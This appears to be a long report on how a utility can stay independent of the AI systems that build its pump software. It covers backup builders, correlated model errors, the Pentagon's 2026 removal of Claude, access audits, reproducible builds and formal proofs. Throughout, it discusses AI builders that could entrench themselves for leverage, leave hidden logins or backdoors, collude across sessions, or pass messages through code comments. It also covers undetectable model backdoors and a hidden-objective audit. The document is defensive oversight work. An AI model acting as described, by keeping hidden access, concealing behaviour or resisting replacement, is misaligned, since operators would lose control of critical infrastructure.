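A utility that can't rely on borrowed engineers for lasting help could use more than one AI builder. It could keep a second source, another builder already able to maintain the program, while the original builder continues the work. It could use successive builders, each taking over the last one's program after a year or two. Or it could have parallel builders write separate versions from the same specification and run them side by side.

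### What each arrangement does to the fallback value

Suppose again that the software is worth 100 a year with the original builder's help and 40 if the staff have to manage alone, which gives the builder leverage of 30. The utility then finds a backup builder that would do the job equally well. If the original builder left, the backup would be the only builder available and could bargain for half of the 60 that its help adds, leaving the utility with 70. That raises the utility's fallback value against the original builder to 70 and cuts the original builder's leverage to 15. If the utility had already agreed to pay the backup 5 for a year of repairs, the fallback value would be 95 and the leverage only 2.5. Much of the protection therefore comes from fixing the backup's price before the utility needs its help.

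Keeping a second builder as a backup loses the least continuity, because the original builder still does most of the work. However, the backup may no longer be ready when it is needed. To be ready, an AI that keeps no memory between jobs needs a signed contract, security approval, a working connection to the simulator and a recent copy of the code and notes. The utility could keep these current by giving the backup one real repair in every five.

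Changing builders gives stronger evidence of replaceability, because each change fully tests the handover package. A builder that expects to leave also has less reason to entrench itself. An intricate program that would give it extra leverage next year is no use if another builder has the job by then. But the builder might still make the program so obscure that the utility cancels the switch to a new builder, so the first switch should come early, while the program is still small.

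Each change of builder can also lose the reasons behind the design. The compiler Naur describes lost its structure over about ten years. A utility that changed builders every two years would have five builders in that time, and would have to issue five sets of logins and make sure it had cancelled four of them.

If a utility has two parallel builders and one disappears, the pumps keep running on the other's version, and nobody has to learn unfamiliar code that night. The fallback value on that day is close to 100. But the utility then has only one program and one builder, and unless it finds another, it will be in as weak a position next year as if it had never had two. This arrangement used to be too expensive for most buyers. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with it again because language models have made extra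 versions cheap to write. But the staff still have to learn two designs, and someone has to test every change twice.

| Arrangement | If the current builder disappears | Continuity lost | Main upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | The backup takes over at the agreed price | Little, if the backup has done recent repairs | A contract, access and practice for the backup |
| Successive builders | The next builder takes over early | Some of the design's reasons at every change | A complete handover each time |
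| Parallel builders | The other version keeps running | Almost none at first, but no spare remains | Two programs to change and test |

### Why a supplier might invite a competitor

Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, describe a case in which a supplier should arrange a second source itself, though it might be expected to oppose one. They consider a monopolist whose customers must pay setup costs before they can use its product.

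Suppose the utility must spend 30 to connect an AI service to its pumps and train its staff. The service is worth 100 over its life, and the supplier promises to charge 50, which would leave the utility 20 better off. Once it has spent the 30, though, the utility would pay anything up to 100 to keep the service. The supplier could then raise the price to 90, and the utility would lose 20 overall. A utility that foresees this won't buy, so the supplier earns nothing.

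The supplier can make its promise of low prices believable by licensing another firm to offer the same service later, because competition will then hold the price down even if the supplier wants to raise it. Farrell and Gallini show that a monopolist can earn more by committing to future competition if setup costs are large and customers anticipate a later price rise, but can typically earn as much without committing if setup costs are small.

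By this argument, a buyer of a deeply embedded system may get a second source just by asking for one, since the supplier gains from the sale. The supplier must not be able to cancel the licence, or the buyer could end up depending on a single supplier again. The argument also depends on buyers looking ahead. A supplier gains little by reassuring agencies that keep no record of past lock-in, and GAO found four US agencies that kept none.

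Competition can also discourage effort. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* models a buyer who keeps open the option of using a new supplier. The option lowers the buyer's future costs, but it also lowers the current supplier's expected future profit, which influences what the supplier does early on. Hart and Moore's chef had the same problem, but the problem matters less for an AI company that sells the same model to everyone.

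All of this applies to the company selling the system. An AI that wanted to stay indispensable for its own reasons would gain nothing from reassuring the customer, so the utility can't expect the AI builder to welcome a rival.

### What rotation does to people

Experimental evidence suggests that rotating staff weakens relationships that work against the public. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested a German government policy of regularly moving officials out of posts exposed to corruption. Students at the University of Bonn played a game in pairs, one as a firm and the other as an official, but the instructions never mentioned bribery.

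In each round, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. If she accepted, she received three times that amount, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned. She then chose between two options. The honest option gave each of them 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The official received the bribe before she chose, so a purely selfish official would keep it and choose the honest option, and bribery worked only if officials returned favours.

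Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with 54 people whom he re-matched at random in each of 30 rounds. With rotation, the average bribe offer was 43.7% lower, at 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and bribery caused about two thirds fewer harmful decisions. Firms still offered bribes in a third of the rounds. Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less willing to return favours, but gave mixed results on whether firms offered fewer bribes.

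No real office could change partners every round, and Abbink presents the design as an idealisation that shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size. He also points out that rotation is expensive, because officials have to learn a new job each time and need broader training, which tends to raise their pay.

At the water utility, the relationship to worry about might be between the builder and the night operator who approves every prompt. A new builder wouldn't know the operator's habits, and he wouldn't know how far to trust it. But rotating builders works only if the new one really is a stranger. Abbink's officials had little reason to return a favour to a firm they might not meet again. If the utility replaces one session of a model with another session of the same model, the new session may behave just as the old one would have, and it could return a favour the operator did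 for the old one.

Auditors face a similar trade-off between independence and knowledge. EU law generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years, although member states can allow longer. An auditor who has had the same client for decades may stop asking awkward questions, but a new auditor knows the client less well. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) studied Italy, which had required rotation for decades, and found signs that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first years after a change. A utility that rotates builders should expect something similar, and would do well to avoid changing builders just before the summer peak in demand.

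### Whether separate builders make separate mistakes

A second builder is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Engineers long hoped that separate teams would make different ones. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

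Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions and found that versions failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, notes that many versions failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply.

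A second version still has some value despite this result. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and half of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together on one input in 2,000. That is better than a single version, but 500 times worse than if the failures were independent. Shared mistakes are also the hardest to notice. If both pump programs misread the same faulty sensor and send the same wrong command, comparing them raises no alarm.

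Programmers who never meet can still find the same part of a problem difficult, and AI models have more in common than those programmers because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one set of questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

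Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. Accuracy could matter more. On the first set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often when both were wrong than two average models did. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since good models will agree with each other when the official answer is wrong. But if the pattern is real, the two best builders on the market may also be among the most likely to make the same errors.

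Builders from different companies may also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A utility could therefore pay two suppliers for nearly the same builder and would find out only by testing them.

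Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They measured similarity with a score that allows for chance. In its simplest form, it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a task if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose the utility plants 100 faults in copies of its program, and the original builder and the backup each find 90. If their misses were independent, they would miss only one fault in common and agree on 82 of the 100, for a similarity of 0. If they missed five in common, they would agree on 90, and the similarity would be 0.44. If they missed the same ten, it would be 1. Goel and colleagues refine the score so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement,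 and so that it takes account of how confident each model is.

Similarity also affects whether one AI can check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a model from another family, although the small model had scored 41% and the other 51% on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. A backup builder that resembles the original builder might be similarly lenient about the original's repairs.

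Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested software faults. Agreement on code may well be lower, because a programmer can go wrong in far more ways than a quiz question with a few fixed wrong answers allows. The studies give a utility reason to measure the overlap on its own system rather than assume it is small or large.

How different two builders must be depends on what the utility is guarding against. If the risk is losing the first builder to an export order or a retirement date, a capable model from another company is enough, even if both make exactly the same mistakes. If the utility wants the second builder to catch the first one's mistakes, it should measure the share of those mistakes that the second builder finds. A second builder that found five of the first one's ten mistakes would be worth its fee at most plants, but one that found none would add nothing as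 a check, whoever made it. Ten mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, so the utility should pool its results with other utilities if it can.

There is no good evidence about how different the next builder must be to guard against a builder that hides something on purpose. The fact that two models make the same mistakes doesn't show that they would cover for each other. Another session of the same model is too similar, because it might recognise and preserve whatever the previous session left for it. A builder from another company is a sensible minimum. The utility should also control what passes between the builders, since notes in the code can carry messages as well as explanations.

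### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to replace one AI with others under a deadline. The department chose to end the arrangement while the supplier was still in service, so this was not a case of a builder handing over a finished system. It is evidence about how hard it is to switch AI suppliers, and only indirectly about how hard it is to maintain what one of them built.

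The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would phase Claude out within six months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, dates the formal order to March 6. The order required the department to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

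In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted Claude on classified networks, says that swapping one model for another is simple. Rebuilding what people had connected to Claude, getting security approval for its replacement, and retraining users was slower. People who had learned which of Claude's answers to double-check would have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and might miss its errors while looking for the kinds Claude made.

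Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times. If his estimate was right, some replacements needed two or three times as long as the order allowed. The closest example in this case of an AI-built system outlasting its builder is Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven included prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

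By March, Reuters was also reporting that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still creating automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle. An official said that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's data searches by hand in tools such as Excel, which gives a rough idea of the fallback value for those tasks.

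OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement, but until shortly before then, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (March 17, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other models. Several competitors were available from the start, but the Pentagon had no second source because none of them had the approvals, connections and trained users that Claude had.

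Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, by contrast expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The company made this forecast at the start of the transition, so it is weak evidence that the transition went well.

The Pentagon missed its deadline by about five weeks. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports the department's October 5 statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a narrower account from Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. Asked on November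 20 whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow.

The seven months are a poor measure of how long the work had to take, because the department was fighting a war, many users preferred Claude, and some expected the order to be reversed. A customer that wanted to leave might have finished sooner. A customer whose supplier had cut it off without notice could not have kept using the old model while it switched.

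Anthropic challenged the order in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

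The two courts also considered what power a supplier keeps over a model it has delivered. The California judge found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. In the Washington case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court still found enough risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

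Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it enough that Claude could be a risk, whatever its developer intended. Retained power doesn't depend on intention either, so nearly every AI supplier that trains and updates its own models has some. Replacing Claude with another company's model changes who holds this power but doesn't remove it.

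### Dependence on AI in general

A broader objection is that replacing one AI with another still leaves a utility unable to run its pumps without AI, and several builders could fail the utility at the same time. They might all depend on the same computing provider, fall under the same export order, or insist on the same conditions. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI had also sought protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons when it replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. A customer that switches suppliers to escape a condition may find a similar one in the next contract.

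*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people to do the work. It argues that if AI does more and more of that work, institutions may gradually stop responding to human interests, even if no AI deceives anyone or tries to take power. Competition between AI suppliers wouldn't prevent this and might speed it up. If three builders compete for the pump contract and prices fall, the utility has even less reason to keep an engineer.

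Competition still reduces each individual builder's leverage. Suppose the utility's engineers leave over several years, and the value of the software without any AI falls from 40 to 10. If the utility has a backup builder at an agreed price of 5, its fallback value against the original builder is 95 and that builder's leverage is 2.5. Without the backup, the original builder's leverage would be 45.

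The 45 comes back if all the builders act the same way, even if they haven't planned it together. Suppose two models each refuse one in ten kinds of repair request. If their refusals are independent, both will refuse one kind in 100, but if their training has made them refuse the same kinds, both will refuse one in ten. Kim and colleagues measured shared wrong answers, not shared refusals, so their 60% is not an estimate of this risk. A utility could test for shared refusals by sending both builders the same list of unusual but legitimate requests.

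Competition between builders also doesn't resolve the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, which isn't about bargaining. A town could pay very little for its pump software, change builders whenever it liked, and still have nobody who understood its water supply well enough to specify what the software should do. The utility should therefore estimate two fallback values, one for losing its current builder and one for losing every AI at once. A second builder raises the first value but may lower the second if the utility treats it as a reason to let its engineers go.

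## Checking for access and behaviour the documentation does not show

Replacing a builder doesn't remove its access. Even if the manual is accurate and outside engineers have passed every repair test, the water utility's first builder may still have a working password for the update server. The engineers would have had no reason to notice it, because they were looking for things that break, and a spare login can work for years without causing a fault.

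Most leftover access is probably accidental. An AI that creates a test account in March can easily leave it out of the manual it writes in May, but anyone who steals the account's password can still use it. The utility therefore needs an audit by people or systems other than the builder. The auditors should remove any leftover access before they examine the program, because a builder that can still change the software could make their findings out of date the next day.

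### Listing and revoking access

The auditors can compile a separate list from records that the builder didn't write. They shouldn't start from the builder's list, since they are looking for whatever it left out.

| What to list | Where to look | What the utility does at handover |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | User lists on every controller, server and cloud service | Deletes the builder's accounts and names an owner for each of the others |
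| Keys and passwords | Configuration files, source code, and each server's list of trusted keys | Issues new ones for everything |
| Update channels | The setting on each device for where it fetches new software | Points them all to a server that only the utility controls |
| Outside services | Network logs, invoices and domain registrations | Takes over the account, replaces the service or blocks the connection |

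The utility should replace every key and password, including those the builder was never supposed to see, because it can't prove that nobody copied them. Staff should generate the new ones on a computer that the builder never had access to. They should check that their own logins work before they delete the builder's, or they may lock themselves out of the pumps.

The utility can then block every network connection that isn't on an approved list and see what stops working. If the text-message alarms fail, they relied on an outside service that the auditors missed. A week is too short for this test, because a program may make some connections only once a month, or once a year to renew a certificate. Leaving the block in place permanently is safer.

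The staff can also give the builder access again by accident. If an engineer uses the same model as a coding assistant, on a computer that can reach the pump controllers, the model has her permissions. The utility could choose another company's model for this work, or keep the assistant on a machine with no connection to the plant.

Access could also be built into the pump program, where no user list would show it. To rule this out, the auditors have to confirm that the program they are reading is the one that runs the pumps, and then establish what it does.

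### Rebuilding the delivered program

Engineers read source code, but the control computer runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The delivered machine code might contain something that the source doesn't. *Lila* (2026) calls the belief that the two correspond a fundamental trust assumption in software supply.

Reproducible builds replace this assumption with a test. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if an independent party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. Two of the utility's auditors could each compile the pump program on a separate machine and compare the results with the delivered file. If all three files are identical, the delivered program contains only what those tools produce from that source. This is a much stronger test than comparing the commands that two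 versions send to the pumps over a week, because the versions might behave differently only on a particular date outside that week.

Builds with no hidden changes often fail the test. If the compiler writes the current time into the program, two builds made a minute apart will differ. Other common causes are the name of the build folder, the order in which the computer lists files, and random values. The Reproducible Builds project, which members of the Debian community started in 2015, has produced tools to remove these differences, and most packages in the Debian and Nix software collections are now reproducible. *No Snake Oil* (2026) summarises earlier research that found generally low rates of reproducibility elsewhere. On PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, the most common cause of mismatches was the date stamped on files in an archive. A utility that wants to run this check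 should require reproducible builds in the contract. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a mismatch has to work out whether it comes from something harmless, such as a date.

The check must also continue after handover. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* calls a program verifiable if an outsider who has only the finished program can recover enough information to rebuild it. After ten years the utility may have one running program and forty versions of the source code, so each program should carry a record of the source version and tools used to build it.

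An independent server has tested the apps published by F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, since 2018, according to *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026). Such servers are rare. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducibility protects users only if someone independent rebuilds the software and someone acts on the result. Nobody else will rebuild one town's pump program, so the utility would have to do it for every update and refuse to install any version that didn't match its own build.

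### Checking the compiler

The two auditors might get identical files because they used the same altered compiler. Reading the compiler's source code wouldn't rule this out, since the compiler was itself compiled, often with an earlier version. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made this problem famous in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a defence that uses a second compiler. Suppose the utility doubts compiler A, and has both its source code and its machine code. In the simplest case, where A compiled itself, the check has three steps:

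1. An unrelated compiler, T, compiles A's source code. The resulting program should behave like A, but its machine code will be different, because T translates code in its own way.
2. The auditors use this new program to compile A's source code again.
3. They compare the result with the machine code of A that they doubted.

If A matches its source code, the two files should be identical, because both are translations of the same source by the same rules. A match shows that A's machine code corresponds to its source, provided T doesn't contain the same alteration as A. T can be slow or have other faults, as long as it translates A's source correctly. A mismatch might be due to tampering, or only to a difference in a date embedded in the files.

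Most utilities will never need to do this themselves, because they can require the builder to use a well-known public compiler, preferably a version released before the builder started work. The check matters if the builder supplied its own compiler for the pump controllers. T should then come from a source unrelated to the builder, since similar models can share mistakes.

Neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling shows that the source code is harmless. If the source code of the pump program contains a second way to log in, a perfect rebuild will contain it too.

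### Proofs that do not depend on the builder

The staff may not have time to read the source code, and tests cover only the situations that someone tries. A machine-checked proof covers every situation that a specification describes. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do, such as "the program never opens the east tank's outlet when the tank's sensor reads 60% or lower". The builder supplies the program and a proof that it meets this specification, and a small program called a checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

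If a sound checker accepts the proof, the conclusion holds, even if the proof is a million lines long and comes from an AI that wanted to deceive the utility. The utility therefore doesn't need to trust the builder or understand the proof. The checker has to be trustworthy, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and the same one works for every program.

The utility does have to control what the checker receives. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work, with precautions a utility could copy. Its grader starts from a fresh copy of the project and adds only the parts the agent was allowed to write, so the agent can't weaken the specification. The grader also rejects proofs that depend on an unapproved axiom (a statement the checker accepts without proof), because an agent could otherwise assume what it had to prove.

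Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), which used Claude Code, a general coding agent, to write them instead. AI has improved quickly at writing verified software. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported that language models could write a verified program from a given specification for 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 26.8% in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. *Vero* (August 2026) set a much harder test in Lean, with 43 multi-module projects that together contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 of the projects in full, and ten were not completed by any agent.

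The agents sometimes avoided a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. This could help a utility, because a simpler program is easier to take over, but the program could also be slower unless the specification covers speed. On the harder projects, agents that rewrote the code often broke proofs elsewhere, so a small repair to a verified pump program might require a lot of new proof. The utility's engineer might then be able to change the program but not verify it again without an AI.

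### Checked and unchecked mathematics

Mathematicians have recently received a large amount of AI work, only part of which has machine-checked proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the manuscripts, written by an internal model, on October 6 and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had formal versions in Lean.

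To rely on a result with a Lean proof, a reader has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but can leave the argument to the computer. Without a Lean proof, a specialist has to follow every step. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found only seven that seemed relevant to him and only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is with the more than half that lack Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Specialists can't have read more than a fraction of the unchecked work in a day, so the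 three withdrawals out of 722 can't be used to estimate the error rate.

Even a checked result can mislead someone who reads only the written version. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with a paper and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two don't correspond. For one estimate, the paper claims that four extra derivatives of a function are enough, while the closest Lean result requires five and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

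In a simpler example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial and an incorrect proof of it, then asked the model to write that proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof instead. The Lean check was valid, but it was not evidence that the original proof was correct.

A utility could have the same problem if its manual gives one rule in the program as the reason the east tank keeps its reserve, while the accepted proof depends on a different rule. An engineer who trusted the manual could then remove the rule the proof depends on. Running the checker again after the change would reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to keep the checker as well as the certificate.

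### Whether the specification is what the utility wants

A proof is only as useful as its specification. The rule about the east tank refers to the sensor's reading, so if the sensor sticks at 70%, the program can drain the hospital's reserve and still satisfy the rule. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Proof* that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed only in ordinary language.

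Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming tasks and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test still failed on some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised its completion rate from 85.0% to 95.1%, but having it write its own brought no improvement. When Ma and colleagues audited the model's specifications, those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour. The paper reports that 56% of the specifications passed, but it also gives failure rates of 51% for completed tasks and 92% for the others. If these figures cover the same specifications, fewer than half passed. Either way, a utility shouldn't let the builder write the specification unsupervised.

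A high verification rate can show very little about whether programs are correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on what the main code should return, so the verifier had established only lesser facts, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately defined specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a condition can be meaningful without such a reference, and that the earlier method never asked for one. Their own system always required the reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

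They give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Similarly, if the utility's specification ruled out excessive pressure but had no requirement for supply, a program that never started a pump would satisfy it.

Faulty programs can reveal a weak specification. Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject the original, broken code, then made small changes to the correct code to see whether the specification rejected those too. The utility's engineers could change the east tank's limit to 40% in a copy of the program and try to verify that copy. If the checker accepts a proof for it, the specification is too weak. Careful reading isn't enough, because human reviewers missed errors in *Vero*'s specifications. Some of these errors were found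 only because agents could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy.

A specification may also fail to cover additional behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use "innocuity" for the requirement that any part of a system not derived from its requirements must do no unacceptable harm. A program could satisfy every rule about tanks and still send the utility's records to another computer. The utility can try to specify everything the program may do, including its connections, but it is easier to run the program where it can connect only to the pumps and sensors.

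### Limiting the program while it runs

The utility can also enforce a rule without proving that the program obeys it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding components that nobody fully understands with simpler guards, or runtime monitors, that check the components' behaviour during operation and intervene when they break a rule. Their example is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when it leaves, and an ordinary guidance system can then take over. The safety argument depends on those two systems, so the AI can be as complicated as its designers like.

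At the utility, the guard could be a separate device between the pump program and the controllers. It would block any command to draw water from the east tank when the level is 60% or lower, and any command to start a pump within 20 seconds of another. It might need only a few hundred lines of code, which one engineer could read in a day and someone could probably verify. The utility should have someone other than the builder write it, and should give it separate passwords and its own level sensor. If the guard relied on the pump program's readings, a wrong reading would make both fail.

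A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard would have to locate pedestrians, which would probably require machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such guards worth having but can't give strong assurance for them. A water utility is more like the aircraft, because a float switch can measure the level in a tank.

The guard also needs a safe fallback when it intervenes. Stopping the pumps protects the pipes but eventually empties the tanks, so the guard might instead run the pumps on a fixed schedule until someone arrives. Suppose the water supply is usually worth 100, and the schedule would keep it at 30 whatever the program did. A builder that could otherwise have reduced the value to zero would then have leverage of 35 instead of 50. Its leverage stays at 35 only while it has no login to the guard.

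A guard limits the damage, but a program can do harm without breaking any of the guard's rules. It could waste electricity every night for years, or keep the tanks just above their minimum levels so that they were nearly empty before a fire. Stricter rules would catch more of this but also interrupt the program more often when nothing was wrong, and operators who see many false alarms may switch the guard off.

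### When the system contains a trained model

Suppose the pump program uses a small neural network to forecast the next day's demand for water. The network is a file of perhaps a million numbers adjusted during training. The utility can copy the file and confirm that nobody has changed it, but an engineer can't tell by reading the numbers what the network would forecast on the hottest day in thirty years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers hope a network that works on its training examples will work on similar ones, but have no strong way to guarantee it. Methods that prove a network's output won't jump when its input changes slightly have worked only for fairly simple networks, and they don't show that the forecast is correct.

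Testing gives limited confidence. Under a rule of thumb that Bloomfield and Rushby use, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running that long again without failing, if nobody knows anything else about it. A year of good forecasts therefore gives about even odds of another good year. If engineers had studied the design and were 95% confident that it had no faults, the same record would support a prediction of about ten more good years. Nobody can study a network in this way, so the utility has to rely on the weaker prediction.

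The rule also assumes that the system will keep behaving as it has in the past, and a hostile builder could make that assumption false. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing will find. A clean test record therefore can't rule out deliberate tampering, however long the record is, though the result is not evidence that any AI has tampered with a system in this way.

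Retraining avoids the problem by replacing the file. If the utility has ten years of records of demand and weather, another engineer can train a new forecasting network from them with standard tools, and anything hidden in the old numbers is gone. This works best when the records come from meters. If the network chooses pump commands and the engineer trains the replacement on the old network's past commands, the replacement will learn to imitate the old network, perhaps including its faults. Retraining is practical only for small networks, since a utility couldn't train its own version of a large language model.

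Retraining is less useful for finding out whether the old network has undocumented behaviour. Two networks trained on the same data usually end up with different numbers because training starts from random values, so a difference does not show that anyone tampered with the old network. If the builder recorded its data, code and random values, the utility might be able to reproduce the old network's file exactly. It would then know that the network came from that data, but would still have to find out whether someone had tampered with the data.

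Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance requires. The methods can still help an investigator. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data all found it, partly with interpretability tools. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and failed. A utility should therefore ask for the network's file and training data as well as the right to use the network. The exercise is weaker evidence about a network that shows no sign of a problem, because the teams knew they were taking part in an audit, and a failed search doesn't show that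 a network has no hidden objective.

The forecasting network is a good candidate for a guard. Any forecast more than, say, 40% away from the figure for the same day last week could go to an operator, and the system could use last week's figure in the meantime. The network could then cause some waste but probably not an empty tank. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task itself to make a simple guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track instead of a shared road. The utility could similarly let a network advise on tomorrow's demand while an ordinary program controls the pumps. If the network had to spot intruders on camera, a simple device such as a float switch could not check its answers, and the utility would need a person to watch the screens.

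## Keeping operators able to run the system unaided

People who only watch a program run the pumps get no practice at running them. A utility can therefore pass every test at handover and find a few years later that it can't manage without the builder. Suppose eight operators could run the plant by hand on the day of the handover, and a quarter of the staff leave each year. After three years only three or four of the eight remain, and they haven't worked the pumps by hand since the handover. The utility has also called the builder back to add a well, replace some sensors and fix dozens of small faults, and the manual describes only some of these changes. F has fallen, but nobody has noticed because the pumps run as well as before.

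### The practice that automation takes away

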